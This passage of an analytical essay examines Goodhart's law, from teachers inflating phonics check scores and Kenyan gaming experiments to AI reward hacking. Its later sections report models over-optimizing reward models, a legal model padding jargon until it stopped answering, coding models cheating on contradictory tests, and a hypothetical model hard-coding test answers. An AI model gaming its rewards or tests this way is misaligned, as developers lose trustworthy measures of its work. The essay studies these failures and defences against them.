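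Manheim doesn't discuss the pass mark for the phonics screening test, but its history is useful for judging whether secrecy helps. Schools knew in advance that the mark would be 32 in 2012 and 2013, and in both years unusually many children scored exactly 32. In 2012, 7% scored 32, while just under 2% scored 31. In *The new phonics screening test for children* (2012), Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who blogs as deevybee, saw the 2012 jump as clear evidence of manipulation.

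| Year | Pass mark | Did schools know it beforehand? | Scores at the pass mark | Pupils who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 pilot | 31 to 34, depending on the version | No, officials set it later | No spike | 30% |
| 2012 | 32 | Yes | Spike | 58% |
| 2013 | 32 | Yes | Spike | 69% |
| 2014 | 32 | No | No spike | 74% |
| 2016 | 32 | No, but it had never changed | Smaller rise | 81% |

The *Phonics screening check 2012 technical report* suggests a more innocent explanation, that teachers were allowing for errors in the test. It estimates with 95% confidence that a child's true score is within five marks of the recorded one, so a child who scores 31 may well have reached the standard. But chance also lifts some weaker readers to 32, and there is no sign that teachers marked them down. Generous marking can also harm children who need help, since the school may not give it to those who pass.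 Bishop later told Whittaker, in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’*, that teachers might dislike labeling children as failures or might fear that the results would count against them. We can't tell from the spike which motive mattered most, because all of these explanations depend on teachers knowing the pass mark.

Estimates of the effect on the 2012 pass rate vary widely. The Department for Education first smoothed the scores between 26 and 35, which lowered the rate from 58% to 54%. It then predicted borderline pupils' results from their other characteristics, which lowered the rate to 46%. The department considered the second method more robust, but that method counted a borderline pupil as a pass only if the predicted chance of passing was above 50%. If 100 pupils each had a 40% chance, the method would count no passes, although about 40 would probably pass.

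In *Good and bad news on the phonics screen*, Bishop smoothed the scores for 2012 and 2013 and estimated that the pass rate was about 6 points too high in each year. The official rate rose by 11 points in 2013 but only 5 in 2014. Subtracting 6 points from the 2012 and 2013 rates gives a rise of 11 points each time, from 52% to 63% to 74%. On these figures, the apparent slowdown in 2014 was due to the inflated earlier results.

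The government responded to the spike by withholding the pass mark until after the 2014 check. The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014) shows no spike that year. The pass mark was still 32, and teachers still gave and marked the check themselves. This is good evidence that knowing the mark had caused the spike. The pilot supports this too, although it differed from the 2012 check in other ways.

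Bishop had predicted that teachers would guess the mark, since changing it would make years harder to compare. In June, Tes (2016) reported that the pass mark was 32 for the fifth year running. That year's scores again rose steeply around 32, though Whittaker notes that the rise was smaller than in the first two years. Manheim's warning about secrecy would lead one to expect this, since the test used new words each year but kept the same pass mark. The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* (2025) acknowledges that the mark has become predictable because it has stayed the same.

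In 2026 the pass mark changed from 32 to 31. The official notice, *Phonics screening check* (2026), explains that the mark can vary slightly because some years' words are harder than others. The change allows a natural test of whether teachers had been marking to the number they expected. If they had, unusually many children should have scored 32 in 2026, even though 31 was enough to pass. The overall pass rate rose from 80% to 82%, according to the 2025/26 edition of the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment*, but it can't settle the question, because a child nudged up to 32 passes under either mark. The test requires the number of pupils at each mark, which the Department's *Phonics screening check mark distribution* gives for 2022 to 2025.

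The phonics check also shows a weakness of fixed standards. Because the pass mark is 32, raising a child's mark from 15 to 25 doesn't change the pass rate, but raising it from 31 to 32 does. The government has since announced an ambition for 90% of Year 1 pupils to pass. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, warns that such targets draw attention to borderline pupils and suggests aiming to raise the average mark instead. That would give schools credit for helping the weakest readers and remove the extra reward for reaching 32. However, marking any child below full marks generously would then raise the school's average.

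Hiding the pass mark made the scores more accurate, but the check was meant to help children read. Campbell and Kelly (2024) of the Education Policy Institute, a research organization, studied national data on children who were in Year 1 between 2009 and 2018. Their report, *Reading the data*, found no evidence that the check had improved reading. The share of children who met the expected reading standard at age seven, adjusted for differences between pupils and schools, was 85%, 86% and 88% in the three years before the check could have had an effect, and 90%, 91% and 91% in the next three. The earlier improvement continued but slowed.

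These figures don't prove that the check failed. Every school started it in the same year, so there was no comparison group, and Campbell and Kelly say a definitive national evaluation is impossible. Progress may also have slowed because few children were left below the standard. Teachers themselves assessed children's reading at age seven, so those results might have been inflated too.

The Department for Education points instead to England's results in PIRLS, an international reading test for older primary pupils. England scored 558 in the 2021 round, well above its 539 in 2006. But Campbell and Kelly note that the score had already recovered by 2011, before any of the children tested had taken the phonics check, and has not changed significantly since. They also report a survey in which 27% of teachers said the check leads schools to neglect other important parts of the curriculum, while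 15% said it helps them focus on what matters most.

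## Controlled experiments on people and on AI systems in training

The phonics check had no comparison group. Experimenters can create one by randomly assigning people to different metrics. Researchers have done this in Kenya, first with teachers and later with smartphone users.

### Two experiments in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools. In half of them, chosen at random, teachers could win prizes based on their pupils' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers didn't come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The program also penalized schools for pupils who missed the exam, which gave teachers a reason not to keep weak pupils away. More pupils took the exam, but teachers could still raise scores by coaching.

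The second experiment tested secrecy and pre-gaming more directly. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an app that paid 1,557 people in Nairobi according to how they used their phones. The app imitated lending apps that use phone records to assess borrowers.

To measure how easily people could change each behavior, the researchers first offered random rewards, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. In their model, changing a behavior by x actions a week takes effort worth ½cx² cents, where a larger c means the behavior is harder to change. Someone paid b cents per action therefore does best by changing the behavior by b/c actions a week. With c at about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for outgoing calls, a reward of one cent per action would lead to about 29 extra texts or two extra calls a week.

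Participants then received challenges such as earning up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The app guessed using one of two rules. The standard rule relied on how people had behaved without rewards. For income, it added money for outgoing calls and texts received and deducted money for texts sent. The robust rule accounted for the gaming predicted from the first stage. In the final estimates, it cut the deduction for each text sent from about 0.5 cents to 0.1 cents, because people could easily send fewer.

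Some participants saw only the challenge, while others also saw the formula and a calculator to work out their pay. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) gives, for each group, the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid. The results cover income, intelligence and several other traits.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
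| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, so allowing for gaming removed about 59% of the increase. Allowing for gaming also didn't raise the error when the rule stayed secret.

The evidence for pre-gaming is stronger than the evidence for secrecy. As a check, Björkegren and colleagues excluded people who had already been paid for a behavior that appeared in the rule. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But both rules had larger errors when they were kept secret, at $4.41 for the robust rule and $5.12 for the standard one. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45, so this may be due to chance, but the check does not support the idea that secrecy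 improved the decisions.

Secrecy did make it harder for people to tell what the rule rewarded. When the rule was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. People told to act like high earners tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The design also favored secrecy, because nobody received a secret challenge after seeing the formula for the same trait. People can't raise their income much in a week, so the experiment can't show whether a secret metric makes them pursue the goal instead of the metric.

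The app also predicted income poorly even in weeks without rewards. Phone use in those weeks explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have raised the typical error by only about 1%. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues found that disclosing the rule raised the error for income by 13%, even with the robust rule. A flat payment would probably have done better than either disclosed rule, which supports Manheim's option of abandoning measurement. Commercial lenders have more data, so they may have more to lose by abandoning it.

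Gaming does the most damage when some people are better at it than others. If everyone sent ten fewer texts, the designer could adjust the formula, and the ranking of participants wouldn't change. But the researchers estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior twice as easily as those at the 10th. A disclosed rule therefore partly rewards skill at gaming, which makes it less accurate and less fair.

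Few designers could run such an experiment first, so it matters whether people's predictions are a good substitute. For the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The costs implied by their answers correlated with the measured ones at 0.75 but were too low overall. The 2026 appendix instead uses costs estimated from hypothetical survey questions. For income, the model predicts that a rule based on these estimates would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's advantage under disclosure. Nobody has tried the survey-based rule on real participants, but the result suggests that a rough idea of which behaviors are easy to fake is useful even when the exact numbers are wrong.

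### Why an AI objective is a metric

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, because training a neural network means adjusting it to improve a number. A chatbot's developer can't write down a formula for a good answer, so people rate sample answers and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When a model is trained to write code, the score may come from automatic tests. In both cases, the model improves at whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer wanted it.

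Manheim says very little about AI in the 2023 article. He cites Thomas and Uminsky and the 2018 paper on the variants of Goodhart's law, and he adds in the conclusion that poorly designed metrics will be exploited, both those people use and those inside machine learning algorithms. In the 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant made the stronger claim that Goodhart effects are fundamental to the problem of aligning AI with a goal. They argued that these effects matter more the more powerfully a proxy is optimized, which makes them especially important for AI. Neither paper tests any design advice on an AI model.

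### Limiting maximization

The classic experiment on over-optimizing a reward model is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized a language model against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

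One of their methods was to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The true gain roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers are from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and reaches zero at d = 4.

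This is good evidence for Manheim's advice to limit maximization, since stopping at the peak gave better results than either not optimizing or continuing past it. But Gao and colleagues could identify the peak only because they had the true score, and a developer without it has to guess when to stop. Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point helped about as much as stopping early.

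A limit can also be set too high to take effect. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately rewarded only how legal an answer looked, by counting citations, legal jargon and words. They capped the reward for each feature at three standard deviations above the original model's average, so the reward for length kept rising until an answer reached about 308 words. But the software cut off every answer at 256 tokens (word fragments), or about 193 words, so the cap on length never took effect.

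The reward climbed throughout training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%. Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and as its responses grew to fill the available space, the share with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Accuracy among answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell, with one of five correct.

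Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or reached its word limit before it could answer. Their proof that not answering is the best response to their reward mainly shows that answering earns nothing extra. A model that wrote equally long, jargon-filled text and then answered would score just as well, if it had the space. Running the trained model again with a higher word limit would help settle this. The experiment also had no comparison run with a cap that worked, so it shows how a cap can fail but not how much a better one would have helped.

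### Using several measures

The AI counterpart of diversification is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues either used the lowest score from the group or lowered the score when the models disagreed. These methods almost eliminated over-optimization when the researchers chose the best of many sampled answers. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the methods reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for drift from the original model prevented it.

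Combining reward models helps when they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues compared groups whose members had separate initial training with groups whose members differed only in the final stage. The first kind did better, presumably because its members had less in common. But neither kind eliminated the problem, because every member shared some errors that the language model could exploit. Manheim's warning about adding measures that people can exploit in the same way therefore applies to AI too, as the earlier calculation with two proxies also suggests.

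*Better Call Reward* reports an extreme case of shared error. Its reward combined three measures, but a model could raise all of them by writing more text that sounded legal, and none depended on whether the answer was right. Sahoo and Shenk then tried an automatic check of whether citations had plausible volume, year and page numbers. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's test answers passed. They conclude that only looking up each case in a database would be enough. One accurate measure of correctness would probably have helped more than several more measures of style.

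Developers now often score answers against a list of criteria instead of asking for one overall rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to judge answers against criteria written for each question. Models trained this way did better on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than models trained on a single overall rating. This is encouraging, but HealthBench also scores answers against lists of criteria, so a model might improve on it by learning to satisfy this kind of grader without giving better medical advice.

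### Holding some tests back

A measure that isn't used in training can reveal gaming even if it is no more accurate than the measure that is used. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimizing one proxy and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate the true result. In the earlier example of selecting the top 1%, the chosen states averaged 3.77 on the metric but only 1.88 on the goal. A second metric with independent noise would average 1.88 among those states, matching the goal. But if the designer also starts selecting on the second metric, it will overestimate the result too.

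The same method works on institutions. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study of English hospitals under pressure to see emergency patients within four hours. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in time, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been.

Coding models show why developers need held-out tests. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a sorting function that passes five visible tests. The model could write a function that recognizes those five lists and returns stored answers, which would pass every visible test and fail almost any new one. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring what it had been asked to do. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing. But these models had already been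 trained, so the result doesn't show that hidden tests would still prevent cheating if their scores were used as rewards in training.

A held-out test also needs to differ enough from the training material. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases resembling a test of misbehavior. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits, so the training would have seemed to work if judged by the test alone. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task less like the test, cut its misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. These results support Manheim's advice to watch other measures after introducing a metric, and suggest that those measures should cover situations the training didn't imitate.

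### Where the comparison with people weakens

Keeping a metric secret stops working much sooner in training than it did in Nairobi, because each score reveals a little about the metric. Sahoo and Shenk never showed their model the scoring formula. The model produced eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. After about 15,000 scored answers, it wrote longer responses with more citations and jargon. The participants in Nairobi received one payment a week, and most of their changes under secret rules went the wrong way.

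This is a faster form of the erosion that Manheim warned about. Changing the secret criteria often should slow it, but the model will still learn whatever they have in common. A held-out test stays useful longer because the model gets no reward from it. It can still leak through the developer, who may try 50 versions of a model and release the one that does best on it.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant thought secret proxies might work against ordinary adversaries, such as employees, but were unlikely to hold against superintelligent ones, which could presumably work out what the designer was measuring. The legal model needed neither that ability nor a goal of its own for training to uncover the formula, so secrecy can fail with models far less capable than the ones Garrabrant worried about.

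Randomization also loses much of its value. The earlier coin toss between two tasks made an employee divide their time only because they disliked risk. Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward, and tossing a coin between two measures gives the same average as giving each half the weight. Randomizing would therefore make training noisier without changing the average reward for gaming either measure.

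People and language models also differ in how they respond to promised rewards. Rewards in training change the model itself, whereas a promised reward only adds to its instructions. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, added incentives to the instructions given to two language models across 240 runs and found no detectable effect on how often they completed their tasks. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, and a model already doing all it can couldn't improve. Still, one can't assume that a promised bonus motivates a model as it might an employee.

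Some of Manheim's constraints also matter less in training. Björkegren and colleagues limited each rule to three behaviors so that people could follow it on a small screen, but a developer can use hundreds of criteria without confusing the model. Concerns about fairness and trust limit how secret or random metrics for people can be, while developers can hide tests from a model or change its criteria without having to win its trust. If a model games its reward, developers can go back to an earlier copy and try again, whereas a school can't redo a year of teaching.

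But fairness still matters to the people the finished system evaluates. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states, that rewards length and sophisticated vocabulary. It gave students from mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorized passages to use in their essays. Thomas and Uminsky recommend involving the people a system will affect in choosing what it measures.
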